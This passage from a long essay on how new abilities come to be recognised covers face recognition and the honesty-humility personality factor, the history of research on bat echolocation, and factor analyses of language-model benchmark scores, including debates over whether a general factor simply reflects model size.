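| Ranking faces by similarity, with all of them in view | 124 | 0.60 | 36% |
| Identifying celebrities | 1,219 | 0.52 | 27% |
| Rating one's own ability to recognise celebrities | 190 | 0.37 | 14% |
| Recognising abstract art | 4,475 | 0.26 | 7% |
| Recognising pairs of words | 3,003 | 0.17 | 3% |
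| IQ tests | three studies | 0.01 | under 0.1% |

The earlier batteries lacked this comparison. The first two tests differ from the Cambridge test in what people do and in how long they must remember a face, yet all three correlate well. The art and word tests also measure memory, but they correlate only weakly with the Cambridge test. Unreliable measurement can't explain this pattern, because it would have weakened the correlations among the face tests too.

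### People at the other extreme

Research on prosopagnosia concerned people who are very poor at recognizing faces. *Super-recognizers* (Russell, Duchaine and Nakayama, 2009) tested four people who said they were unusually good at it. One of them said, "It happens only with faces," and another had learned not to tell near-strangers where they had crossed paths, because it made them uncomfortable (Davis, 2020, *CCTV And The Super recognisers*).

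*Use-inspired basic research on individual differences in face identification* reports that all four super-recognisers scored higher than every one of 25 ordinary participants on two tests. One was the Cambridge test, and the other involved identifying celebrities from pictures taken before they were famous. Turning faces upside down also hurt the four's performance more than other people's, and it hurt people with lifelong prosopagnosia least. This helps to rule out that the four were just more attentive or had better memories, since those advantages should have helped with upside-down faces too. Russell and colleagues concluded that super-recognisers are about as good with faces as people with lifelong prosopagnosia are bad.

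The four volunteers showed that the range of ability was wider than researchers had thought, but they were too few to show how common such people are. *Capturing specific abilities as a window into human individuality* (Wilmer, Germine and colleagues, 2013) used online results from 1,471 people to study the middle of the range. Face recognition was separate from general visual and verbal memory there too, which suggests that lifelong prosopagnosia is one end of a continuum. *The inter-association between face processing, intelligence, and autistic-like nonverbal communication* (Walker, Palermo and Gignac, 2025) cites estimates that the condition affects 2 to 3% of adults, and warns that common methods of diagnosis may miss at least half of them.

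### Twins and intelligence

If an ability is real and stable, it may run in families. *Familial Transmission of Developmental Prosopagnosia* describes five adult siblings. Three met the criteria for the condition and two had milder difficulties, but none showed trouble recognising objects. Siblings share a home as well as genes, so researchers use twins to separate their effects. Identical twins share essentially all their genes, and fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people, but both kinds usually grow up together.

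*What can individual differences reveal about face processing?* reports a twin study that Wilmer and colleagues published in 2010. Scores on the Cambridge test correlated at 0.70 in 164 pairs of identical twins and 0.29 in 125 pairs of fraternal twins. If growing up together had caused the resemblance, the two correlations should have been similar. Doubling the difference between them, a standard way to estimate the genetic share of the variance, gives 0.82. Genes can't account for more of the variance than identical twins have in common (0.70), so sampling error must have affected at least one of the correlations. In *Genetic specificity of face recognition*, Shakeshaft and Plomin (2015) studied more than 2,000 twins and estimated the genetic share at 61%. They also found that most of the genetic influence on face recognition was separate from the genetic influences on other abilities.

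The claim that face recognition is unrelated to intelligence has held up less well. The correlation of 0.01 in the table came from only three studies. In *The association between intelligence and face processing abilities*, Walker, Palermo and colleagues (2023) combined 23 samples, totaling 9,062 people. After correcting for measurement error, they estimated the correlation between intelligence and memory for faces at 0.26. Studies with better intelligence tests tended to find a stronger relationship. The estimate for face perception (comparing faces without having to remember them) was 0.42.

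Some high correlations between face recognition and intelligence partly reflect age. In *Face perception across the adult lifespan*, a study of people aged 18 to 88, face recognition correlated at 0.42 with general intelligence. But older people tended to do worse on both, with age correlating at −0.46 with face recognition and −0.66 with intelligence. Holding age constant reduces the 0.42 to about 0.17.

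A correlation of 0.26 means that memory for faces and intelligence share about 7% of their variance, so a person's IQ is a very poor predictor of how well they remember faces. But the higher figure weakens the idea that face recognition is entirely separate from the abilities psychologists already measured. On this evidence, it resembles other narrow abilities in the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, which also correlate with general intelligence to varying degrees.

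### Faces or objects in general?

It is also uncertain how separate face recognition is from the ability to recognise other objects. Researchers had often compared faces with only one other category, such as cars, and treated a modest correlation as evidence that faces were special. Smithson and Gauthier (2026), in *Is domain-general object recognition ability a novel construct?*, point out that recognition scores for faces and cars correlate at 0.37, which is not unusual for a pair of categories. Scores for butterflies and leaves correlate at 0.56, but those for cars and leaves at only 0.02. Cars may therefore be the unusual category, and a poor stand-in for objects in general.

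Smithson and Gauthier describe a broader ability to tell apart individual members of a category, such as one key from another. In one experiment, researchers used five categories of made-up objects, so that nobody had an advantage from everyday experience, and tested people on each category in three ways. Participants had trained on four of the categories and first saw the fifth in the tests. A single factor explained 89% of the variance in people's abilities with the five categories. Scores on this kind of test help predict who will be good at spotting lung nodules in medical images, even after allowing for intelligence and experience.

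So psychologists may have overlooked a general ability to recognise objects as well as a more specific one for faces. A battery with ten face tests and one car test would make face recognition look like a separate ability, while a battery with one test for each of ten categories would favour the general ability. Smithson and Gauthier also warn that a supposedly new ability may be an old one under another name. They therefore compared the general ability with visual memory, perceptual speed and other established abilities, and concluded that it was distinct, although some existing tests may already measure it.

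### A sixth personality factor

Personality research had a similar problem because it relied on existing words. Many researchers assume that people invent words for the most important differences between people. They collect adjectives that describe character, ask people to rate themselves or someone they know on each one, and run a factor analysis on the ratings, much as Thurstone did with 60 adjectives. Studies in English and related languages led to the Big Five: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability, and intellect or openness.

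*Recurrent Personality Dimensions in Inclusive Lexical* describes how exceptions appeared in other languages. In 1994 a study of Hungarian adjectives extracted five factors, but they did not match the Big Five. Extracting six factors gave a clearer pattern, and studies in Italian and French had similar results. In 2004 the psychologist Michael Ashton and colleagues brought together eight studies in seven languages, adding Dutch, German, Korean and Polish, and found the same six factors kept recurring.

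Psychologists call the new factor honesty-humility because it has honesty and humility at one end and deceit and egotism at the other. Some of the other five factors changed when it was added. Zhou, Saucier and colleagues (2009) explain that agreeableness came to describe mainly even temper as opposed to hostility, and emotional stability mainly self-assurance as opposed to vulnerability. Conscientiousness and intellect hardly changed.

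Longer word lists and the choice to extract a sixth factor both helped researchers find the honesty factor. Many of the newer studies used considerably more adjectives than earlier ones. A list that includes "honest" but not "sly", "greedy" or "boastful" is unlikely to produce an honesty factor, for the same reason that a single face test could not reveal face recognition. But many studies that had supported the Big Five also produced the six factors when researchers extracted one more. Their lists already contained the necessary words, but the analysts had stopped at five factors.

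Saucier (2005) objected that Ashton and colleagues had focused on six-factor solutions whether or not a language supported the Big Five. They had also used a fairly narrow selection of words, those for stable dispositions. A list that included passing moods or general words of praise and blame might produce different factors.

The first objection is partly right, because anyone who asks for six factors will get six. But that doesn't explain why the sixth concerns honesty in both Korean and Hungarian. The second objection is harder to answer, because if researchers in every country choose words by similar rules, those rules may produce some of the agreement between languages.

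Factor analysis played a larger part in finding the personality trait honesty-humility than in finding face recognition, but in both cases researchers first had to widen what they measured. The clues to face recognition came from patients and later from people with exceptional ability. Experimenters built tests around these people, and only then could Walker and colleagues give 253 adults four different face tests and extract a general face-processing factor, which correlated at 0.48 with general intelligence. Researchers got their clue to honesty-humility when a factor analysis of a list of Hungarian words failed to give the expected result.

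## Echolocation in bats and how a new concept is formed

Bats find their way in the dark by calling and listening for the echoes, an ability called echolocation. Most of them call at pitches too high for people to hear. The psychologists who overlooked face recognition used that ability every day, but the naturalists who first studied bats could not perceive echolocation and had no word for it. They noticed in 1793 that bats could find their way in the dark, but nobody could explain how until about 1940.

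### Spallanzani's blinded bats

As History of Information's *Lazaro Spallanzani Discovers Echolocation or Biosonar* recounts, the work began with an owl. The Italian naturalist Lazzaro Spallanzani noticed that his captive owl crashed into the walls if it flew too near the candle and put it out. Bats had no such trouble in the dark. Spallanzani wondered whether they were using some glimmer of light he couldn't see, so he covered their heads with close-fitting hoods, and they stopped flying. According to *Vespertilio*, an old encyclopaedia entry, he blamed the constraint and not the darkness, because a very light hood had the same effect. (A hood may also cover the ears or the mouth, which would have mattered more than he knew.)

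Spallanzani then blinded some bats with hot wires and removed the eyes of others. The University of Bristol's *The Discovery of Biosonar* reports that once the bats had recovered, they flew as nimbly as before, picked out rough stones to hang from and came back from a night's hunting full of insects. Spallanzani also stretched threads across their path. According to the Dutch zoologist Sven Dijkgraaf's *Die Sinneswelt der Fledermäuse* (1946), the blind bats dodged the threads as well as the sighted ones. When the gaps were narrower than their wingspan, bats sometimes drew in their wings to fit.

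Spallanzani then tested the other senses. He coated bats in varnish and flour paste to rule out touch, and they still flew skilfully. Blocking hearing, smell and taste made no difference either, so in 1794 he suggested that bats might have a sense that humans lack.

Blinded bats could still fly, which was a clear sign of an unexplained ability. But the "new sense" proposed to explain it was hardly a concept yet, because it gave no predictions that a further experiment could test.

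### Jurine blocks the ears

Several naturalists repeated the experiments, and one of them, Jurine of Geneva, got a different result. *Experiments on bats deprived of sight* (de Jurine, 1798), an English summary of his work, describes how he hung willow twigs six inches apart and let two bats fly between them. After he cut out their eyes, they flew through the same gaps, and when he blocked those, they found others. He also stretched a net with a hole in it. A sighted bat went straight through the hole, while a blind one stopped, went all over the net, found the hole and passed through without touching the edges.

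Jurine dissected bats to look for the organ responsible, and found very large ears with many nerves. He then tried blocking bats' ears, with mixed results. One bat pulled out its cotton plugs. A bat with its ears full of turpentine and wax flew badly, and so did one with its ears tied up, but a bat with its ears sewn up flew very well. The best evidence came from a horseshoe bat whose ears he filled with wet tinder. It flew tolerably while it could see, but once blinded it hit the ceiling with its head and the twigs with its wings. Jurine concluded that hearing seemed to take the place of sight.

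Spallanzani thought the wax might simply have distressed the bats. The University of Bristol explains that he tested this with wax plugs that had tiny brass tubes through them, so that a bat could have its ears plugged and still hear. The bats flew normally when the tubes were open and were disoriented when the tubes were full of wax, as Oxford University Press also describes. This good control won Spallanzani over to Jurine's view.

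Dijkgraaf's experiments in the 1940s suggest why earlier results had conflicted. Bats with lightly plugged ears hit chair legs but usually still avoided walls, and only a solid plug completely removed their ability to avoid obstacles. One deafened bat that kept swerving at the last moment turned out to have a loose plug. When Dijkgraaf fastened the tips of a bat's ears together above its head, the ear openings stayed clear and it flew normally, but when he fastened them below its head, the folded ears covered the openings and it collided with things. Jurine's stitches may also have left the openings clear.

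In *Entering New Fields* (1997), the historian and philosopher of science Friedrich Steinle calls research of this kind exploratory experimentation. Researchers who have no theory to test vary one condition after another to learn which ones matter. They look for rules of the form "if this, then that", and often have to invent new concepts to state the rules. One of Steinle's examples is Charles Dufay, who electrified many materials in the 1730s and found he could make sense of their attractions and repulsions only by supposing two kinds of electricity.

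Spallanzani and Jurine fit the description well. They tested different species, obstacles and senses, and arrived at the rule that bats whose ears are properly blocked fly into things. But unlike Dufay, they did not form the concept that would have explained their rule. Experimenters can vary only the conditions they think of, and Spallanzani and Jurine took theirs from a list of the senses, so they did not test for a cry that nobody could hear.

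### A century of disbelief

Plugging bats' ears confirmed that they need their hearing, but a willow twig makes no sound, so it was now unclear what a bat could be listening to.

In 1795 Georges Cuvier, the leading anatomist of the time, proposed instead that bats rely on touch, with wings so sensitive to pressure that they feel the air piling up as they near an object. He did no experiments, and Spallanzani's experiments with varnished bats were evidence against the theory, but Dijkgraaf found that it went unchallenged in almost every handbook. Spallanzani had also left his later experiments on hearing unpublished, so few people knew how much evidence there was for hearing.

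Cuvier's theory had the advantage of using a familiar sense in a familiar way. Naturalists of the period also tended to assume that hearing declined from the "most perfect" animals down to the least. *Primal Listening* (2025) quotes the surgeon John Hunter expressing this view in his writing about fish. People who held it had little reason to suspect that a bat could hear sounds that humans could not.

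Oilbirds in South America offered a better clue, because they also navigate by echoes but their clicks are low-pitched enough for people to hear. *Echolocation in Oilbirds and swiftlets* reports that Alexander von Humboldt entered a cave in Venezuela and heard the birds clicking as they flew. Spallanzani's bats had seemed silent apart from their wings, and nobody connected them with the oilbirds.

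In 1908 the American zoologist Walter Hahn divided a room with a row of vertical wires and counted how often bats touched them. The University of Bristol notes that covering the wings with vaseline made no difference. Of the senses Hahn blocked, only the loss of hearing made the bats touch the wires much more often. Grinnell (2018) recounts in *Early milestones in the understanding of echolocation in bats* that Hahn placed the bats' "sixth sense" in the inner ear. Hahn had unknowingly repeated Jurine's discovery, with better numbers, but zoologists ignored him too. Dijkgraaf thinks this was probably because Hahn could not interpret his own result.

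The philosophers James Bogen and James Woodward offer a useful way to describe what Hahn had achieved. In *Saving the Phenomena* (1988), they distinguish data, the records of particular observations, from phenomena, the stable facts for which data are evidence. Suppose a chemist melts several samples of lead and writes down the thermometer readings. The readings will scatter because of small errors, but together they are evidence that lead melts at 327°C. A theory of metals has to explain the melting point and need not explain each reading. (The psychologist Brian Haig builds on this distinction when he describes factor analysis as a way to generate theories.)

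Jurine's observations of individual bats, including the one with the sewn ears, are data in this sense. The phenomenon is that deafened bats collide with obstacles. Bogen and Woodward argue that researchers can establish a phenomenon before anyone can explain it, and Jurine and Hahn both did. The distinction does not explain why other scientists would not believe them. The evidence that bats need their ears was good by 1795 and better by 1908, but without an explanation of what the ears did, most zoologists kept a theory it contradicted.

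### Echoes, but of what?

The missing idea was that the bat makes the sound itself. The inventor Hiram Maxim came close to it in 1912, after the *Titanic* sank. He proposed that ships carry machines that produce low-pitched sound and detect icebergs by the echoes, as he believed bats did with the sound of their wingbeats. But in *A New System for Preventing Collisions at Sea* he wrote that bats have a separate organ that works without ears or eyes.

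In 1920 the English physiologist Hamilton Hartridge realised that the sound of wingbeats was too low for bats to detect small objects by its echoes. An object reflects sound poorly if it is much smaller than the wavelength. Wings that beat 15 times a second produce a basic wavelength of about 23 metres, so a thin twig would return almost no echo. At 50,000 vibrations a second, or 50 kHz, the wavelength is about 7 millimetres. Hartridge therefore suggested that bats use cries above the range of human hearing, which ends at around 20 kHz.

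This was a real concept because it implied that bats make such cries, hear them and get lost without them. But as *Neural Processing of Naturalistic Echolocation Signals in Bats* points out, nobody could test it for about two decades, until a suitable detector existed.

### Griffin, Galambos and Pierce's detector

Donald Griffin was a Harvard undergraduate who had been putting bird bands on bats to follow their migrations. He knew of Spallanzani's and Hahn's experiments but had not read Hartridge. Two acquaintances told him that a physics professor, George Washington Pierce, had built a device for studying the high-pitched sounds of insects. It used a crystal microphone and a horn, and converted ultrasound into audible sound.

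Griffin (1998), in *The History of Neuroscience in Autobiography*, recalls that the apparatus "clicked and rattled delightfully" whenever his bats were active. Pierce and Griffin checked that they were not just hearing claws on the cage wire, and measured short bursts at about 48 kHz, roughly ten a second. But when the bats flew around the room, the detector picked up almost nothing, which counted against the idea that the cries guided flight. In 1938 they published only that bats can produce ultrasound. This was another signal, but it did not yet confirm anything about navigation.

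The following year Griffin repeated Hahn's wire tests and began working with another student, Robert Galambos, who was learning to measure hearing from the electrical activity of the inner ear. In his chapter of *The History of Neuroscience in Autobiography*, Galambos writes that the bats' ears responded to frequencies beyond the 40 kHz limit of his amplifier, so he moved the experiment to Pierce's laboratory. There he recorded responses up to 98 kHz.

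Griffin and Galambos also found out why flying bats had seemed silent. A bat sends its cries forwards in a beam, and Pierce's horn picked up sound from only one direction. When they aimed the horn at an approaching bat, they heard a steady stream of pulses.

They could now test whether the bats needed the cries. Kettering's *Catching Up With Nature* describes a soundproof room with a row of steel wires running from floor to ceiling, a foot apart. *Blind Flying*, a December 1941 newspaper report in the Papers Past archive, says that the bats hit a wire on 36.5% of flights and that blindfolding them did not change this. Plugging their ears left them disoriented, as it had in Jurine's and Hahn's experiments.

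In a new experiment, Griffin and Galambos left the bats' ears open but tied their jaws together and sealed their lips with collodion, a liquid that dries to a film. Grinnell reports that these bats were completely disoriented until the seal cracked, even slightly. If bats felt the air with their wings, or listened to echoes of their wingbeats, a sealed mouth should not have mattered. Their recovery is also evidence that they were not just upset by the handling, since the crack let sound out while their jaws were still tied.

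This confirmed Hartridge's idea after twenty years, but it did not persuade everyone at once. According to Scientific American's *What Bats, Bombs and Sharks Taught Us about Hearing*, one physiologist seized Galambos by the shoulders, shook him, and told him he couldn't really mean it.

Dijkgraaf pointed out that an electrical response in the ear does not prove that the animal hears the sound. He trained a blinded bat by offering it a mealworm whenever he played a pure tone of 40 kHz. After a few feedings, the bat raised its head and turned towards the loudspeaker each time the tone began. When he worked the controls in the same way without producing a tone, it never reacted.

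### A solution by ear

Galambos wrote that instruments for ultrasound and the electrical method of testing hearing had made the solution "inevitable". They made it easier, but Dijkgraaf reached nearly the same answer in 1943 without either. He was working in the occupied Netherlands, and the war kept him from learning what Griffin and Galambos had done.

Dijkgraaf first tested Cuvier's theory by anaesthetising bats and cutting the nerves to their wings. They avoided obstacles as well as before. When he blocked their ears, they collided with everything. He reasoned that since the bats located obstacles by hearing and the obstacles were silent, the bats had to be hearing a reflection. His rooms were quiet at night, so the original sound had to come from the bat.

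He first suspected the noise of flight. But he had noticed that his bats lifted their heads and opened their mouths as they made a faint rattle, like the sound of someone winding a lady's wristwatch. The rattle was a series of ticks, 12 to 16 a second, that came two or three times as fast as a bat approached an obstacle. A bat on the ground noticed objects only while it rattled, and only if they were in front of its mouth.

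To test the connection, Dijkgraaf fitted bats with paper muzzle caps that had breathing holes and a hinged lid. The bats flew elegantly around sticks he held in their way when the lid was open, but flew timidly and hit thin obstacles when it was closed. When he opened it again, they flew well again. The cap evidently did not distress them, since some bats went to sleep with the lid closed.

The rattle consisted of the faint audible ticks that accompany the ultrasonic pulses. People could therefore have heard it at any time since 1793, though usually only from within a metre. At least one person, the German zoologist Martin Eisentraut, did hear it, and mentioned a fine, high ticking from flying bats in a 1937 book. He had the crucial data but did not connect them with bats' ability to navigate in the dark, which they would have explained. Knowing that a bat's own sounds were worth attention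 mattered more than having the instrument.

### Naming the ability

Griffin introduced the word "echolocation" in *Science* in 1944. Science News quotes his definition, "locating obstacles by means of echoes", and notes that he meant it to cover people as well as bats, including people who use radar or measure the depth of the sea with sound. Unlike "sixth sense" or "hearing", the new word could group bats with ships because they solve a problem in the same way.

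Dijkgraaf liked the brevity of "echolocation" but had two objections. Bats seemed to learn more from the sound than where an object was, and "echo" was not quite right at close range. A 2-millisecond call stretches over 68 centimetres of air, so the echo from an object less than 34 centimetres away returns before the call has ended. Griffin and Hartridge seemed to have assumed, by analogy with radar, that a bat must finish calling before it can hear the echo. Dijkgraaf disagreed, because his bats were very good at detecting things at these distances.

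A definition can be useful even if it needs correcting later. An operational definition specifies a procedure for deciding when a concept applies. On the strictest view, the concept means nothing beyond the procedure. The philosopher Uljana Feest argued in *Operationism in Psychology* (2005) that psychologists of the 1930s, including S. S. Stevens, used such definitions more loosely, as provisional tools that let them start investigating something they did not yet understand. (Griffin took courses from Stevens, though the procedure he used for bats was Hahn's.)

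Counting how often a bat touches Hahn's wires, for example, gives "detecting an obstacle" a definite meaning and lets researchers compare blindfolded bats with deafened ones. But the count can miss detections, because a bat can detect a wire and still clip it. Grinnell and Griffin later used a different criterion, the moment when a bat changes its pattern of calls. By this measure, bats detected wires 3 millimetres thick from 214 centimetres away, and wires 0.18 millimetres thick from 88 centimetres. They sometimes had time for only three or four more calls before they had to swerve. The researchers replaced the procedure but kept the concept of detecting an obstacle, as one would expect from Feest's account.

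The account fits the discovery itself less well. Hahn had a good operational definition in 1908, but it did not lead him to the idea of echoes. Counting collisions works equally well whether one thinks bats use touch, hearing or a sixth sense. Griffin defined echolocation only after he and Galambos had demonstrated it, so his definition could guide only later research.

Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) gives the most helpful account for that later research. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with the feeling of hot and cold. Better thermometers then showed that the feeling was often wrong, and scientists repeatedly revised both their instruments and their idea of temperature. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. It can begin from an insecure starting point, as long as that point is good enough to permit the next correction.

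Research on bat calls went through several such rounds. Pierce's detector had made the calls seem like bursts of noise. In 1946 Griffin used a better microphone and an oscilloscope, and saw chirps of one or two milliseconds that fell by about an octave. The hearing expert Georg von Békésy told him not to bother with other species because bats were all alike. Griffin went to Panama anyway and found that their calls varied greatly. In Germany, Franz Peter Möhres found that horseshoe bats make calls averaging 65 milliseconds at a nearly constant pitch. Echoes from anything within 11 metres return before a call that long ends, so the comparison with radar pulses had been too narrow, as Dijkgraaf suspected.

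Chang's account fits the preceding century and a half less well. Iteration starts from a rough standard that people already accept, which for temperature was the feeling in their hands. People can't sense ultrasound, so the naturalists had no such standard to refine. Dijkgraaf's work comes closest to Chang's pattern, because he started from a faint sound he could hear, and measurements with ultrasonic instruments later corrected his idea of what it was.

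The concept also had to change. Griffin had thought of echolocation as a way to avoid collisions, and he assumed that a small insect could not return an audible echo to a fast-moving bat. In the laboratory he could not get his bats to catch insects. In 1951 he loaded a van with a generator, microphones and an oscilloscope, and recorded wild bats as they hunted. They called throughout the chase, and as they closed in they made the same rapid buzz that laboratory bats made when dodging wires. Griffin considered this the most important discovery he had made on his own, and wrote that "our scientific imaginations had simply failed to consider" it. There had been a sign that bats could hunt this way since the puzzle began, when Spallanzani's blinded bats came home full of insects.

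## Factor analysis of language-model benchmark scores

Evaluators of language models start with far more data than the naturalists who studied bats, who had a few animals and had to invent every test. Thousands of models have already been scored on the same benchmarks, and anyone can download the results. Researchers can therefore apply factor analysis to these scores, as Spearman did to those of schoolchildren.

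Factor analysis of benchmark scores treats models as the pupils and benchmarks as the tests. People differ because of their genes and upbringing, but models differ because developers made them larger, trained them on different text or tuned them for different customers. A factor may therefore reflect those choices as much as it reflects an ability.

### From three factors to one

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) was the first attempt to apply factor analysis to language-model benchmark scores. It used the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of tests. Scores on different tasks had an average correlation of 0.56, and three factors accounted for 82% of the variance. The team called them comprehension (33%), language modelling (skill at predicting text, 31%) and reasoning (17%).

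To help name the factors, Burnell, a cognitive scientist, labelled each task with the main ability it seemed to need. Most tasks fell into groups that matched the labels, but a few did not. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Burnell had labelled it a test of knowledge, but it had a loading of 1.03 on the reasoning factor and almost none on the other two. The team suggested that a model has to work out the right answer instead of recalling a familiar wrong one. This explanation is plausible, but confirming it would take new questions.

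Burnell and colleagues' three factors did not fit the data well. Their score on the CFI, a common index of fit that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.70, and psychologists usually want at least 0.90. This is unsurprising, since fitting three factors to 27 tasks meant estimating more than a hundred numbers from only 29 models. A second analysis, using a Bayesian method that works better with small samples, produced similar groups of tasks.

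In a 2024 study, which Ryan Kearns describes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac started with 3,862 entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely downloadable models, and removed near-duplicates until 591 were left. A general factor and a smaller one for reading, writing and specialised knowledge fitted the scores. Every test loaded heavily on the general factor, with an average loading of 0.81, and this factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance. Ilić and Gignac had expected to find abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model of human intelligence, such as quantitative knowledge and fluid reasoning, but no such division fitted acceptably.

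In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analyzed the scores of 156 models on ten widely reported benchmarks. Parallel analysis, which compares the data with random numbers, supported a single general factor. This factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76.

A study that finds three factors does not necessarily contradict one that finds a single factor. The ADeLe Team, a group of AI evaluation researchers, attributes such disagreements to changes in the models and to test batteries that cover too little. For example, Burnell's language-modelling factor could not have appeared without four tests, most of which measured how well a model predicts the next word.

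### Is the general factor just size?

A large general factor does little to help evaluators find unknown abilities, because it shows only that some models are better than others. It may also be an indirect measure of model size rather than an ability, since larger models do better on most benchmarks.

Kearns makes this argument with the largest sample so far, 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. The scores come from 19 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark whose makers kept only tasks on which no model had yet beaten the average person. The tasks include spotting sarcasm, naming the shape a piece of code would draw, and tracking objects that people swap.

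Correlations between tasks averaged 0.64. The highest, 0.93, was between two tasks that involve looking up the properties of items in a list, and the lowest, 0.11, was between judging statements about sports and working out who is lying in a chain of accusations.

Kearns then removed the effect of size. For each task, he fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's score from its number of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The residual, which is the actual score minus the predicted one, measures how much better or worse the model did than its size would suggest. The residuals had an average correlation of 0.48. The largest eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34, out of a possible 19, so the main direction's share of the variance fell from about 62% to 49%.

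An ordinary factor analysis of the original scores found one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared. Kearns's structured capabilities model found three large factors, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. He concluded that the dominant factor was an illusion produced by the language models' size.

But the structured capabilities model differs from ordinary factor analysis in two ways. It includes a term for size, and it also replaces each score with

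log[(score − c) / (1 − score)]

where c is the score a model would get by guessing. (The full version also shifts and stretches the result for each task.) This allows for the fact that progress slows down near a perfect score. On a task with four options, c is 0.25. An improvement from 50% to 55% then counts as 0.29, while one from 90% to 95% counts as 0.77.

One has to make the changes separately to learn which of them split the dominant factor. Kearns fit a version with the new scale and no size term, and it gave almost the same three factors.

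| Scale of the scores | Size term | Share of common variance for the largest factors |
|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 72%, 16% |
| Logistic | No | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| Logistic | Yes | 41%, 36%, 14% |

The logistic scale broke up the dominant factor, and adding model size made hardly any difference. The loadings suggest that the scale may have done this by sorting the tasks partly by difficulty. The factor with 41% mainly concerns simple tasks, such as counting objects and reading tables, on which fairly small models already do well. The one with 36% concerns sarcasm, wordplay and judgments about causes, on which larger models do better. The one with 14% concerns tracking shuffled objects and working out timetables, which mostly only the largest models can do.

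Adding the size term improved two indices that weigh a statistical model's fit against its complexity, though it slightly worsened the CFI, from 0.984 to 0.978. This is evidence that size helps to explain the scores, but it doesn't show that the general factor is only size.

Kearns also tested how well his factors predict scores on a new task. He left out each of the 19 tasks in turn and estimated every model's abilities from the other 18. He then used the weakest 80% of the scores on the missing task to predict the strongest 20%. The average squared error was 1.156 with his factors and 1.473 with principal components, which other researchers had used for the same purpose. His factors predicted scores better on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). About 70% of the difference in average error came from a single task about timetables.

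Predicting from size alone gave a much larger error, 3.561. If the general factor only reflected size, the benchmark scores should not have helped so much. Two of Kearns's other results also suggest that the factor reflects more than size. Size accounted for 47% of the variation in the 72% factor, and a correlation of 0.48 remained between tasks after he controlled for size. Ilić and Gignac found a weaker link, with size explaining 25% of their general factor.

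The number of parameters is a crude measure of scale. Two models with seven billion parameters each may have learned from very different amounts of text, and removing only the effect of parameter count would leave that difference in the residuals. The factor could therefore still reflect scale, but only if scale includes everything a developer puts into a model, such as data and computing power. That is a different claim from the original size explanation, because these inputs are much closer to the causes of a model's abilities than parameter count is.

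Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, studied the same leaderboard but reached a different view of the general factor. They compared six factor structures using models' answers to individual questions from six benchmarks, and preferred the one with a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. After they controlled for who submitted each model and how that person tuned it, scores on the general factor rose steeply with model size. On an index from 0 to 1 of how consistent the effect of size was, the general factor scored 0.97 and none of the six benchmark factors scored above 0.57.

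Hardy and colleagues therefore treat the factor as real and its link with size as one of its properties. Their reading is more convincing than Kearns's. A child's vocabulary also grows with age, but it is still worth measuring in its own right and not just as a proxy for age.

### Claudiness

Model size and developers' ambitions could each make all the scores rise together. The research group Epoch AI keeps a large database of benchmark results, in which the median rank correlation between benchmarks is 0.73. The correlation is nearly as high for benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding (0.68), as for those in the same category (0.79). Because the scores are so strongly correlated, the group combines them into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

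In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham looked for what the index leaves out. The index drew on 39 benchmarks at the time. Many models had missing scores, so he filled the gaps with estimates from similar models before running a principal component analysis. The first component captured about half the variance, and its largest weights were all positive. The second was borderline statistically significant, and the rest looked like noise.

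The second component gave large positive weights to benchmarks on which models act as agents, such as operating a computer or doing office work. It gave negative weights to tests of video and visual reasoning and to very hard mathematics. Burnham first read it as an ability profile, "good at agentic tasks, but bad at vision… and also bad at math?" A colleague he showed it to said, "it's Claude", and Burnham named the component "Claudiness". The five models with the highest scores on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

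Burnham found a signal that could reflect either a skill or a particular company's models. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, so its models would show the same profile in either case. To distinguish the two explanations, an evaluator would need models from other developers with the same priorities. If those models also scored high on the component, the profile would reflect a way of training rather than something specific to Claude.

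Claudiness also bears on what the general factor is. Burnham describes two possible worlds. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but developers pay for all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would rise together in both worlds. The contingent world adds another possible explanation to those psychologists have given for *g*, because the common cause would be developers' budgets rather than something inside the models.

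Burnham took Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on coding had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Ilić and Gignac had a related doubt about their own factor, and thought the scores were better evidence of a model's achievement, meaning what it has learned, than of its intelligence.

Burnham suggests that a better way to tell the two worlds apart would be to find a benchmark that measures something unusual, has not leaked into the training data, and might or might not correlate with general capability. But outsiders rarely know what a model was trained on, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual.

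One result from Haznitrama and colleagues comes close to this test. They adapted three tests that neuropsychologists use on people, including Raven's matrices, which ask for the missing piece of a visual pattern. Performance on the three tests together correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks, but the correlation for the picture version of Raven's matrices was only 0.09. We would expect a low correlation if the skill needs its own investment. However, the study tested only ten models, so the true correlation for the picture version could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7.

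### Does the general factor fade?

If developers specialise more than they used to, the general factor should weaken. Krakauer (2026) argues in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that it has weakened. He collected published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, divided them into periods, and computed the first principal component of the scores on four benchmarks for each period. The benchmarks cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming.

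| Period | Models with all four scores | Variance in the first component |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

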